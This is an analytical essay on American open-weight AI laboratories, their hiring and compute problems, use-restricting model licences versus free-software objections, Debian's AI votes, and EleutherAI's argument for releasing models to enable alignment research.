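Most of the strongest American AI companies keep their best models closed, so an American laboratory committed to openness offers researchers something few of its rivals do. If openness attracts talent, such a laboratory should hire well. Four of them provided a test of this in 2025 and 2026: the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Nemotron team at the chipmaker Nvidia, and the start-ups Reflection AI and Thinking Machines.

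### Ai2 and the loss of the OLMo team

Researchers who joined Ai2, the Seattle non-profit behind the fully open OLMo models, could expect nearly all their work to be made public. Nathan Lambert joined in 2023 and eventually led the later stages of OLMo's training. In *Farewell Ai2*, published in his newsletter Interconnects when he left in June 2026, he calls the job offer "an absolute no-brainer" because it would greatly improve his open work.

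He also says he was almost unknown when he arrived, and attributes much of his rise to senior scientists moving to closed companies just as public interest in AI surged. This left few prominent researchers who could publicly explain how language models were trained. The career value of open work (r in the earlier formula) may therefore increase as other laboratories become closed, at least for researchers who explain things well.

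Ai2 nevertheless lost much of the OLMo team. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in March 2026 to work on larger models, and board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, or about 5 percent of a staff of roughly 200. They included the core of the OLMo team, who knew how to build the institute's best-known models.

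One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi, had recently defended open research in NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, saying it mattered that academics and non-profits could take part in progress that might otherwise be confined to "a few closed labs". She presumably still believed this when she moved. According to GeekWire, she, Farhadi and a third researcher also kept their posts at the University of Washington.

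Ai2's funding had also become less certain. Its main backer had stopped providing an overall annual budget and now asked for proposals, and people familiar with the matter told GeekWire that this had contributed to the departures. Lambert blamed a wider fear of missing out, "especially financially driven", among people who had once wanted to be professors. He nearly joined a large company himself, but now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on advanced AI. He concedes that OLMo was far behind the best models, even those of its own size.

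### Nvidia's volunteers

Bryan Catanzaro, one of three Nvidia vice-presidents in charge of the company's Nemotron models, estimated in January 2026 that about 500 employees worked on them almost full-time. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, he calls Nvidia "a company of volunteers", meaning that its staff can easily find other jobs and largely decide for themselves what to work on.

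He once wanted to forbid AI researchers at Nvidia from publishing papers that were not clearly part of Nemotron, but dropped the idea because it would have caused resentment. Instead, the leaders divided the project into about twenty areas, put one person in charge of each, and let the whole company see the meetings and proposals. This openness helped Nvidia recruit its own employees to the project, much as a public project attracts contributors, because they could see where they might help. About 2,000 people received invitations to a Nemotron staff meeting that month.

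Catanzaro was frank that Nvidia publishes models out of self-interest, not charity. It has to understand AI in detail to design its next generation of chips, and it sells more chips when more people build AI. This makes its promise of openness fairly believable, since Nvidia doesn't depend on selling access to a model. It even accepted the legal risk of releasing training data.

Nemotron became popular but did not become a leader. Lambert told Catanzaro that the small Nemotron 3 Nano was on course to be one of the most downloaded models in its size range. By November, however, Lambert (2026) judged in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that the project had strong people and the right ambition but had not yet achieved its goals.

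### Reflection AI and Thinking Machines

Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build coding agents. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion and began to present the company as America's open frontier laboratory. By July 2026 it had grown from roughly 60 people to about 230, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Because the company raised the money and adopted the new mission at the same time, it is impossible to tell which attracted the staff.

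Reflection released its first large open-weight model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026 under a standard open-source licence. It scored 18 on an index of general ability compiled by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, and came eleventh of the twelve open-weight models listed. FutureSearch noted that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 or 47 on the same index in late November. Reflection's main computing cluster had come online only in June, so Beam is weak evidence of what the team could do with more time.

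Reflection rents that cluster for about $150 million a month, or nearly $8 million a year per employee. If all 230 employees accepted $100,000 a year less because they liked working in the open, the company would save $23 million a year, enough to rent the cluster for less than five days. Openness is worth much more to Reflection if it brings in people the company could not otherwise hire.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 and said it would frequently publish papers and code. Two of her co-founders, John Schulman and Andrew Tulloch, were among the researchers whose pay OpenAI had compared with rival offers in 2016. Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and in January 2026 two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

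Lambert called Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small the best Western open-weight model in a while, though still far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. He also suggested that the company had only now fully committed to open models. The co-founders who left may therefore have seen it as a promising start-up that published some of its work. If so, their departures are weak evidence about the appeal of openness.

### Patel's claim that the obstacle is talent

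Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, offered an explanation for these results on a podcast in November 2026. When the host, Jordan Schneider, wondered why nobody in America had spent a few billion dollars to build an open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek, Patel answered, "It's not money, it's talent, man." Lambert quotes the exchange and agrees with Patel.

Patel said that the most talented people mostly work at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, while the rest are spread across a hundred start-ups. He thought Thinking Machines had an excellent team, but not as good as Moonshot's. He considered Moonshot's team probably as skilled as those at the leading American laboratories, but held back by a shortage of computing power. He also said that DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's Grok team had regularly fallen behind the best Chinese laboratories despite spending more.

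The comparison with Moonshot supports him, because a skilled team got ahead of richer competitors. But DeepMind and Meta, two of the companies he named as having the best people, are also on his list of those that fell behind, so gathering talent in one place is evidently not enough. Money and talent are also harder to separate than he implied, since high pay is one reason the best researchers are at those companies.

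The strongest American open-weight models of late 2026, Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open, fit his argument reasonably well. Both companies are rich and can attract experienced people in many ways besides openness, and both did better than the laboratories that had made openness central to their identity.

Lambert added that the people best able to attract talent are "the ones at the front of movements", and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been one of them for American open models. Catanzaro's career partly supports this. He returned to Nvidia in 2016 because Huang asked him to build a research laboratory there, and he says he admired its leaders' commitment and stability. He also advises researchers to think carefully about which "tribe" they join. A researcher who follows this advice might choose an open laboratory because they admire its leader, and might leave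 when that leader does.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after a scandal over his personal relationships, and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Lambert called this a major setback. He expects Huang's generous funding for open models to "very likely dry up" while Nvidia focuses on stabilising itself and serving customers, and he warns that competitors may poach its staff more easily.

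Huang had about 60 people reporting directly to him, and Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that few could get things done without him. A programme that relied on his enthusiasm may now have no equally powerful defender.

Nvidia still has a financial reason to support open models, as Lambert acknowledges. If a few large customers dominate AI, they can design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. On 1 December the company announced a new generation of models, Nemotron 4, with the first due in early 2027 and partners including Mistral and Databricks, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). Nvidia must have planned most of this before Huang left, so its next budget for open models will be a better test of Lambert's prediction.

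### What closed laboratories offer instead

Closed laboratories have more money to offer. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data reported in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). They spend much of their money on chips, and Lambert writes that they buy so much computing capacity that start-ups serving open models struggle to get enough. Access to chips may matter more than salary to a researcher whose idea takes a lot of computing to test.

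*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the most sought-after researchers receive pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some have favourable vesting schedules for their shares. Their employers let them post freely about their successes and their views of the AI race, so they can build a public reputation without releasing any model weights. They also work alongside other leading researchers, and some believe the safest way to develop powerful AI is inside a careful company.

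The best available retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. In 2025 it estimated that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

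Anthropic therefore kept a larger share of its staff than Meta did, although Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness is a strong reason to stay. But Meta is a much larger company where most people don't build language models, and Anthropic's staff owned shares in a fast-growing start-up. The figures also predate Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign.

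Later evidence comes mostly from news reports about individual moves. Gurman and Wagner (2025), in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, reported a move from a closed laboratory to one that was then publishing its models. In 2026 the OLMo researchers went to Microsoft, and Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, joined Anthropic. Reporters tend to cover famous people, so these reports can't show how often ordinary engineers move, or in which direction.

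### Engineers around the model, and the chips they need

Patel's argument is about the few people who can lead the training of a top model. Openness may matter more to the many lower-paid engineers who build tools, data sets and software around the model, and this may also be true at Meta. Many of the 500 people on Nemotron work on making models run well on Nvidia's systems, and Catanzaro says getting people to adopt Nemotron 3 Nano required help from across the company.

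An employer that publishes its models also has a large pool of potential recruits. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, carried out with the research firm SlashData, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Half used both, though, so the survey doesn't show that most developers would prefer to work for such an employer.

Openness can also take up the time of the engineers it attracts. Lambert told Catanzaro he was glad Ai2's code wasn't more popular, because researchers ended up helping users and the institute couldn't support more of them.

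A different reply to Patel is that open laboratories lack computing power. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Lambert launched in 2025, estimates that leading the field would take several clusters, each with more than 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. It argues that dividing the same investment among many small projects would not produce leading models. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that traditional open-source projects never had hardware and energy costs on this scale. Volunteers can't train a frontier model on their own computers, which were enough for writing much of an operating system.

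A shortage of money for computing explains Ai2's difficulties better than a lack of appeal to researchers does. Its largest public project, supported by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, has $152 million to spend over five years, about what Reflection pays for one month of computing. Farhadi left to work at a larger scale. When talented people leave for this reason, the open laboratory becomes weaker, which makes it harder to raise money for chips.

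A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot leads the open-weight rankings despite what Patel calls a big deficit in computing power, and Meta released a disappointing Llama 4 when it had more chips than almost anyone. Nvidia makes the chips, but it sells most of them and has not said how many the Nemotron team could use. Catanzaro blames some of Nemotron's slow progress on groups within Nvidia that built overlapping models and each needed their own chips. Better coordination helped with that problem, which higher pay or a stronger commitment to openness would not have fixed.

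### What researchers demanded in 2026

Researchers at closed companies had unusual bargaining power in 2026 and mostly used it to ask for caution. Curi reports that OpenAI employees helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill that would require independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

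More than 1,000 people, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives now had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Zuckerberg had made a similar argument to investors about openness in 2024.

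In Curi's account, the researchers wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices and let outsiders check them, but did not demand the release of weights. A company can disclose more and allow outside checks while keeping its models closed, which would not satisfy free-software advocates.

This doesn't mean that AI researchers in general care more about caution than about openness. Those at OpenAI and Anthropic, like the OpenAI staff Meta tried to recruit in 2025, had already chosen to work for a closed company. For staff who want weights released, publishing them without permission would also be a serious breach of security. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

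## Licences that forbid harmful uses, and the free-software case against them

Like researchers at closed companies, some developers of open models wanted caution. They had already tried to combine it with publication by releasing weights under licences that forbid harmful uses. Free-software advocates reject these licences because they limit the freedom to run a program for any purpose. They make a good case that such licences would not stop a dangerous user, but they have said much less about how to stop one.

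### BLOOM's thirteen forbidden uses

The BigScience volunteers published their language model BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lets people copy, change and share a model but bans particular uses. BigScience (2022) listed thirteen restrictions, none of which mentions weapons. People may not use BLOOM to break the law, exploit minors, impersonate others, spread false information to harm others, give medical advice or predict whether someone will commit a crime. They must also label whatever it writes as machine-generated.

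BigScience based the list on its own documentation of the model, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and planned regulation such as the EU's AI Act, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

Anyone who shares BLOOM must bind their users to the same bans through a licence or contract. Offering the model as an online service counts as sharing it. The duty also covers modified versions, including models trained to imitate BLOOM's output. If a company fine-tunes BLOOM and sells it to a chain of clinics, the sales contract must ban using the model for medical advice, and the chain must impose that ban on its doctors. Copyleft passes on users' freedoms in a similar way, but a RAIL also passes on limits.

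BigScience also reserved the right to remotely restrict misuse of the model, and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigScience has no practical way to reach a copy on a computer that never goes online. Even so, a free-software advocate might dislike this clause more than the bans, because it gives the developer control over users' copies.

### Who could enforce the bans

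In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, several of whom helped create these licences, write that the owner of a model can sue a violator for breach of contract or for infringing the owner's intellectual property. An owner who runs the model as an online service can also cut off the violator's access. Once the weights are public, the owner can only sue or threaten to sue.

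Contractor and colleagues expect the threat to work mainly on companies, whose lawyers check licences before engineers may use a piece of software. A company that thinks only about money will obey if

chance of losing a lawsuit × cost of losing > gain from the banned use

For example, a company might gain $50,000 from a banned use but face a 5 percent chance of losing a case that would cost it $2 million. Its expected loss is $100,000, twice what it would gain, so it should obey the licence. An anonymous user whom nobody can detect has an expected loss close to zero.

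Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that an independent developer may be unable to take on a large corporation. They suggest that developers publish lists of violations together and find lawyers who will work for free.

It is also unclear who has the right to sue. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a commentary on the general version of BLOOM's licence, describes a hypothetical case in which another company improves a BigScience model and somebody then misuses the improved version. By default only the owners of the intellectual property can sue, and the commentary notes that these might be the original contributors or the later developer. A person harmed by the misuse might own none of that property. The commentary compares this with a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy didn't write the software in Vizio's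 televisions, but it bought some of them and argues that the GNU General Public License therefore entitles it to the source code. If courts accept that reasoning, people other than the developer might be able to enforce a RAIL too.

### Earlier bans, and Llama's

Attempts to restrict how software is used are older than large language models. The software for JSON, a common format for exchanging data, had the licence condition "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues point out that this is hard to enforce because most users can persuade themselves they aren't doing evil. In 2019 the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote a more specific version, the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* calls her a leading figure in a movement to limit the freedom to run software, and says that relatively few projects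 have adopted its licences.

Meta added its own list of forbidden uses to Llama 2 in 2023. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences with such restrictions, including Llama 2's and BLOOM's, and sorted them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences banned discrimination, disinformation and illegal uses. Llama 2's also restricted military uses. Meta's separate rule about companies with more than 700 million users was unrelated to harm.

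### Stallman's case for the freedom to run

In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman argues that developers should not have the power to restrict how people use their programs. He compares a program to a pen. People will write terrible things with pens, even orders to torture a dissident, but he holds that a pen's maker should not be able to control what its customers write.

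He also expects the bans to multiply and conflict, because people disagree about which uses are wrong. One developer might forbid experiments on animals, which Stallman supports. Another might forbid military use, but Stallman has backed efforts to persuade armies to adopt free software. Users of an operating system built from such programs would have to check the licences of hundreds of components before each task. He thinks most would switch to proprietary systems.

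Stallman thinks the bans would not stop the worst offenders. Developers rely on the state to enforce their licences, so a government that practises torture can ignore a licence that forbids it and have the lawsuit dismissed. He also doubts that copyright law, on which free-software licences rest, can support any conditions about use.

Stallman wants governments to prohibit harmful acts, and thinks licences should only protect users' freedom. A fraudster who uses free software is still breaking the law, so a licence that forbids fraud adds nothing.

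The Open Source Initiative applies the same rule. The sixth of the ten points in its Open Source Definition, which Mozilla lists, forbids licences from discriminating against fields of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. Supporters of restricted licences don't accept that this settles the matter. *Ethical Licenses Talking Points* calls the definition a political document, drafted in private and later adapted for marketing. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites the definition as proof that bans are wrong, but it doesn't answer Stallman's arguments about the effects of such bans.

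### A model that could help build a weapon

Stallman's examples are ordinary programs such as text editors and compilers. A harder case for his argument is a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, published under a licence that forbids this use.

His point about wrongdoers is the strongest. Someone planning mass murder already risks life in prison, so the prospect of a copyright lawsuit would hardly deter them. They can run the weights in private, so the developer would probably learn of the violation only after an attack. Contractor and colleagues reply that licensing is one tool among several, and it could do some good at a company that hosts the model for customers. The company would have to include the ban in its contracts, which would give it clear grounds to close a suspicious account, though a responsible host could write that rule itself.

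His argument that prohibitions belong in law is nearly as strong here. BLOOM's licence would cover the pathogen mainly through its ban on illegal uses, the kind of clause he calls superfluous. McDuff and colleagues reply that laws are slow to pass, may be too weak, and can't easily cover the faults of a particular model. Their example is an error-prone translation model, which is harmless for recreation but dangerous for medical documents. Such a fault justifies a warning from the developer, and perhaps a ban on medical use, but their reply applies less to biological weapons, which most countries already prohibit.

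However, existing laws mostly punish people for making a weapon or trying to, and punishment may come too late if the weapon can kill thousands. A government could instead restrict the release of the model. Stallman doesn't consider such restrictions in his essay, because publishing software like a text editor didn't carry this risk.

The prediction that bans would multiply is less convincing for a narrow clause against weapons of mass destruction, since hardly anyone would object to it and every developer could use the same wording. In practice these licences go much further, as the 22 kinds of clause show. McDuff and colleagues want to standardise the wording and let developers pick clauses from a menu, as people do with Creative Commons licences for text and images. This would make the licences easier to read, but a user who combined several models would still have to obey all their bans.

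Stallman's objection to developers' power is weakest here. The model might supply expertise that the attacker could not get any other way, whereas a pen contributes almost nothing to an order to torture someone. A ban on making the pathogen would take nothing away from nearly all users. BigScience wrote that it did not aim to impose its values on users but was determined to protect the community from inappropriate uses. That position is reasonable for a weapon.

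Some of BLOOM's other bans are less reasonable. The licence forbids a nurse in a village without a doctor from asking the model for medical advice, even if no other advice is available. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, yjernite invited comments on BigScience's behalf, and one user objected to the rule about labelling machine-generated text. Even a narrow weapons clause would leave difficult cases, since vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as attackers. Under a restricted licence, the developer decides, at least initially, which of these users to sue.

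Stallman's essay says that developers can influence what people do with a program by choosing which functions to write, and that they have no duty to add features suited to uses they oppose. An AI developer could follow this advice by leaving certain virology papers out of the training data. Users would keep their full freedom to run the model, but it would contain less information about pathogens. Limiting a model this way is harder than leaving a feature out of a text editor, because a large model can acquire abilities that nobody planned, and a skilled user could train it on the missing papers. Leaving the papers out would still probably obstruct an amateur more than a licence would.

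### The definition of open-source AI

The dispute over restricted licences is about what users may do with a model. Free-software organisations have argued more among themselves about what a developer must give users.

The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Users must have the same four freedoms as with free software. The developer must publish the weights, the code used for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must also identify any data that others can obtain, but may withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records. BLOOM and Llama 2 don't meet the definition because their licences ban some uses. The definition has no safety requirements, so a model that helps with weapons could qualify.

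The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded in 1985 to support GNU, disagreed about the data. It announced on 22 October 2024 that a working group was developing criteria for free machine-learning applications, and released a preliminary statement, as FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) reported. The FSF wants users to have the complete training inputs as well as the weights and code. In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a supporter explained that most of the work on many models is collecting and selecting data, so outsiders who can't see the data can't collaborate as equals.

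The FSF's rule would exclude many useful models, because developers often don't have the right to republish everything they trained on. But users who want to change what a model learned from need the data itself.

Publishing the data would also affect safety, though neither organisation built its case on this. Outside researchers could look for the origin of a dangerous behaviour, including examples that someone had planted on purpose. They could also see which virology papers the developer had left out, but so could anyone who wanted to put them back.

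The FSF has not finished its criteria. In a 2025 conference talk, *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz called them a work in progress and said they themselves were not experts in machine learning. The FSF-hosted Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page still describes the question as open and rates only the software in AI applications, not the models.

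### The Free Software Foundation on Responsible AI Licences

The FSF was more definite about restricted licences. In April 2026 its licensing manager published a post calling RAILs nonfree and unethical. According to *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), the main argument is that any software licence that denies users their freedom is unethical by definition. This argument will persuade only people who already accept the definition.

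The post also made a better argument, which Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length. RAILs don't require developers to publish the training data, settings or source code that users need to control their own computing. A company can therefore forbid surveillance in its licence, advertise the model as responsible, and still keep users from finding out how it works. This criticism applies less to BigScience, which started the licences and published a great deal about BLOOM, than to some other developers who use them.

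The FSF instead recommended public support for software that respects freedom, strong copyleft licences, and well-funded organisations to enforce them. It expects people with more free software to collaborate more on tools that pose no "moral dangers". These measures might reduce a company's power over its users, but none of them would stop a user from building a weapon.

A month earlier the FSF had asked for the release of some of the most capable models in the world. TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) reports that the FSF believed Anthropic had trained its models on a biography of Stallman whose copyright the foundation holds. The book's licence requires works derived from it to remain free. Citing copyright and users' freedom, the FSF urged Anthropic and similar developers to give users their trained models, training settings and source code.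 Anthropic could not recall the models once it had released them.

### The Software Freedom Conservancy and Debian

The Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free-software projects and also sues companies like Vizio, has concentrated on the more practical problem of how to use language models to write free software. In its advice on the subject, *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC*, the Conservancy says that AI presents software-freedom activists with particularly difficult challenges that one statement can't resolve.

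Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, a post on the Conservancy's blog, writes that over the previous few months more and more people had reported breaking into devices they owned to install their own software against the manufacturer's wishes. Nearly all of them had used a language model. Gingerich sees a huge number of problems with these models, but finds it hard to ignore how they help people control their own technology. A safety researcher might see the same reports as evidence of a growing ability to break into computers. Breaking into someone else's device takes similar skills, and a model can't easily determine who owns the device.

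Debian is a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system. In April 2025 one of its developers, Mo Zhou, proposed that an AI model without its original training data or training program should not count as free, even under a free licence, and would therefore be barred from the main section of Debian's archive. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) shows that eight developers formally supported the proposal but that Zhou withdrew it before a vote. One of the main objections was the difficulty and expense of storing the raw data, according to a message on Debian's mailing list in May 2025.

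Another developer, Thorsten Glaser, wanted to go further and treat anything produced with a model as no freer than the model itself. Someone objected on the mailing list in February 2026 that this rule would ban the Linux kernel and the Python language, whose developers already accepted help from AI. Debian cannot function without the kernel, so it could hardly have adopted the rule.

In August 2026, Debian voted on whether its contributors may use language models in their work. There were eight proposals, and 1,045 developers were eligible to vote. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won, beating its closest competitor by 203 votes to 148. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, and it holds contributors responsible for everything they submit. A proposal to ban AI-written contributions needed three times as many votes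 for as against, but got 144 for and 257 against. The developers have still not voted on whether a model without its training data counts as free.

The winning text sensibly forbids contributors to reveal confidential information about security flaws to outside AI services without authorisation, and requires a human to oversee large automated changes. The losing proposals raised broader harms, including climate damage, fraud and risks to users' mental health. None of the eight discussed weapons or people losing control of an AI system. Debian's developers were deciding how to maintain an operating system, so the omission is weak evidence of what they think about those dangers.

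### Whether use restrictions were losing ground

Restricted licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found that in September 2022 RAILs covered 1 percent of the Hugging Face model pages that stated a licence. Their share rose to 10 percent in January 2023 and 24 percent, or 41,700 pages, a year later. Another 3,566 pages used Llama 2's licence.

These figures overstate how many developers chose the restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a version of BLOOM's licence, and anyone who published a modified copy had to keep the licence's bans. Thousands of people published such copies, and each one added to the count. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licences by downloads instead of pages, RAILs fell from second place to fourth.

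By 2026 the licences for DeepSeek's models, Reflection AI's Beam and Meta's Muse Glimmer had no bans on harmful uses. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, an otherwise hostile commentary, notes that Glimmer was released under the Apache licence, but Meta kept its own terms for Muse Spark Open. Use restrictions were probably becoming less common among leading new language models. Their share of all published models is unknown, because nobody seems to have repeated the Hugging Face count since January 2024.

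Competition for developers is one likely reason companies drop licence bans on harmful uses. Contractor and colleagues cite research finding that permissive licences attract more contributions and can lead people to abandon rival projects with stricter terms. A company that hopes to hire from among its contributors has the same incentive to drop the bans. Doing so may put off a few engineers. The four developers McDuff and colleagues interviewed had all chosen restricted licences, partly because they worried about what others would do with their work.

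## EleutherAI: releasing models to make alignment research possible

The free-software organisations that argued over licences said little about how to make AI safe. Volunteers founded the research group EleutherAI online in 2020, and it published large language models because its members thought alignment researchers needed them. One founder, Connor Leahy, later came to favour secrecy and strict limits on AI, while Stella Biderman, who took over the group, still defends openness.

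### A laboratory on a chat server

OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020 but kept its weights private. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to reproduce the model in public. EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the founders hadn't expected to get very far but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic. They named the group after the Greek word for liberty.

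According to Wikiwand's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy reverse-engineered GPT-2 in his student room in 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full model. That work gave him free access to Google's AI chips, which the volunteers used to train their first models. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered them free use of its chips for a much larger model. In return, EleutherAI had to thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights. Biderman told members that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". The promise to publish therefore helped EleutherAI get computing power, which later American open laboratories struggled to afford.

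Openness also brought in people. Anyone could join the server and read almost every discussion, according to *EleutherAI*, an account by members (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). A member with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone and then asked for volunteers. Newcomers could read a project's whole history, see where it was stuck and offer to help. Phang and colleagues had seen people with little background in computer science and no research experience become core contributors, or even lead projects, within weeks.

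The members' reflections after the first year resemble the answers to Lakhani and Wolf's survey. Most wrote about having fun, learning and being around clever people, and none mentioned a user's right to change software. Shivanshu Purohit joined partly because he was annoyed that he had no access to GPT-3, and friends he made there helped him find his first stable job. Biderman called herself a hacker "in the original sense of the word". These people mostly gave up spare time rather than a salary, so their example doesn't show that openness would persuade someone to leave a well-paid job.

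EleutherAI also had trouble keeping volunteers. Phang and colleagues report that some lost interest, delivered late or never finished their work, and that outsiders could publish the group's ideas first. In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute funded by donations and grants. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

### The argument for publishing

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives the group's reasons, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper about its largest model, expands on them.

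EleutherAI argued that safety researchers need large models to study. It said the first AI able to transform society might be a bigger version of existing language models, so researchers should examine language models before they became dangerous. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's size would not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over.

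GPT-3's record showed little about how people would misuse published weights, because OpenAI controlled access to the model. A developer could also meet much of the research need by lending its weights to selected researchers under contract, though the researchers would depend on the developer's approval. Black and colleagues conceded that GPT-NeoX-20B was "not the system we need to align", and findings about a small model may not apply to a much more capable one.

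EleutherAI also argued that others would build such models anyway, and several well-funded organisations were already training comparable ones. In its view, OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that simply making a model larger worked. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1 percent of bad actors to cause over 99 percent of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. Black and colleagues added that companies and governments rich enough to train their own models were far more likely to cause large-scale harm than a random individual.

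This is fairly convincing for propaganda, where a rich organisation can do much more than one person. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where a single attacker with a model's help might kill many people. EleutherAI also wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could. But few people can get that many chips for free, and a frontier model now takes far more to train. Publishing a frontier model today would save a poor attacker much more than publishing GPT-J did in 2021.

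The group's other main argument was that secrecy leaves safety work to the companies. In its 2021 retrospective, EleutherAI wrote that businesses have reasons to play down risks and discourage outsiders from looking for faults. Black and colleagues believed that the laboratories with the latest models employed far fewer people on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities. Since then, companies with closed models have hired safety teams and AISI has tested their models, but outsiders still need permission to study them. This is a good reason to give independent researchers access, but companies could do that without releasing the models to everyone.

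### Did the releases speed up AI?

EleutherAI accepted that publishing models might accelerate capabilities research and so bring dangerous AI closer. Black and colleagues thought their contribution to this would be small, because the organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI already had better models and the most valuable knowledge, that scaling worked, was already public.

They were probably right about the leading laboratories. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion weights and came out almost two years after GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But their argument doesn't cover new companies, which could learn a lot from a working model. EleutherAI also published its training code and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, both of which help people build models as well as study them. Members contributed to BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion too. The releases may therefore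 have done more to increase the number of competent developers than to improve the most advanced models.

Working in public created a further risk. Phang and colleagues admit that, although the group could think carefully before releasing a model, it could not check every conversation for dangerous ideas before strangers read it.

EleutherAI never promised to publish everything. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues wrote that their case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances". They were writing about models well behind the frontier, and using their argument to defend releasing the most capable models goes beyond what they claimed.

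### What researchers learned from the models

| Date | Release | What EleutherAI published |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | The Pile | 800 gigabytes of training text |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | Models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | A model with 6 billion weights |
| Early 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | A model with 20 billion weights, and copies saved during training |
| 2023 | Pythia | A family of models, with copies saved during training and the order of the training data |

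Public training data made some of the clearest results possible. Black and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Razeghi and colleagues compared GPT-J's performance on arithmetic with the contents of its training data, the Pile. The model did much better on calculations that appeared often in the data, which suggests that it was partly remembering answers instead of working them out. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on GPT-3, because its training data was secret. The result matters for safety because test scores can mislead people about what a model can do.

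In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues used the GPT-Neo models and the Pile to measure how much training text a model can reproduce, and found that larger models memorised more. Meng and colleagues used both GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-2 to trace where a model stores particular facts and to edit them, so their work didn't depend entirely on EleutherAI's release.

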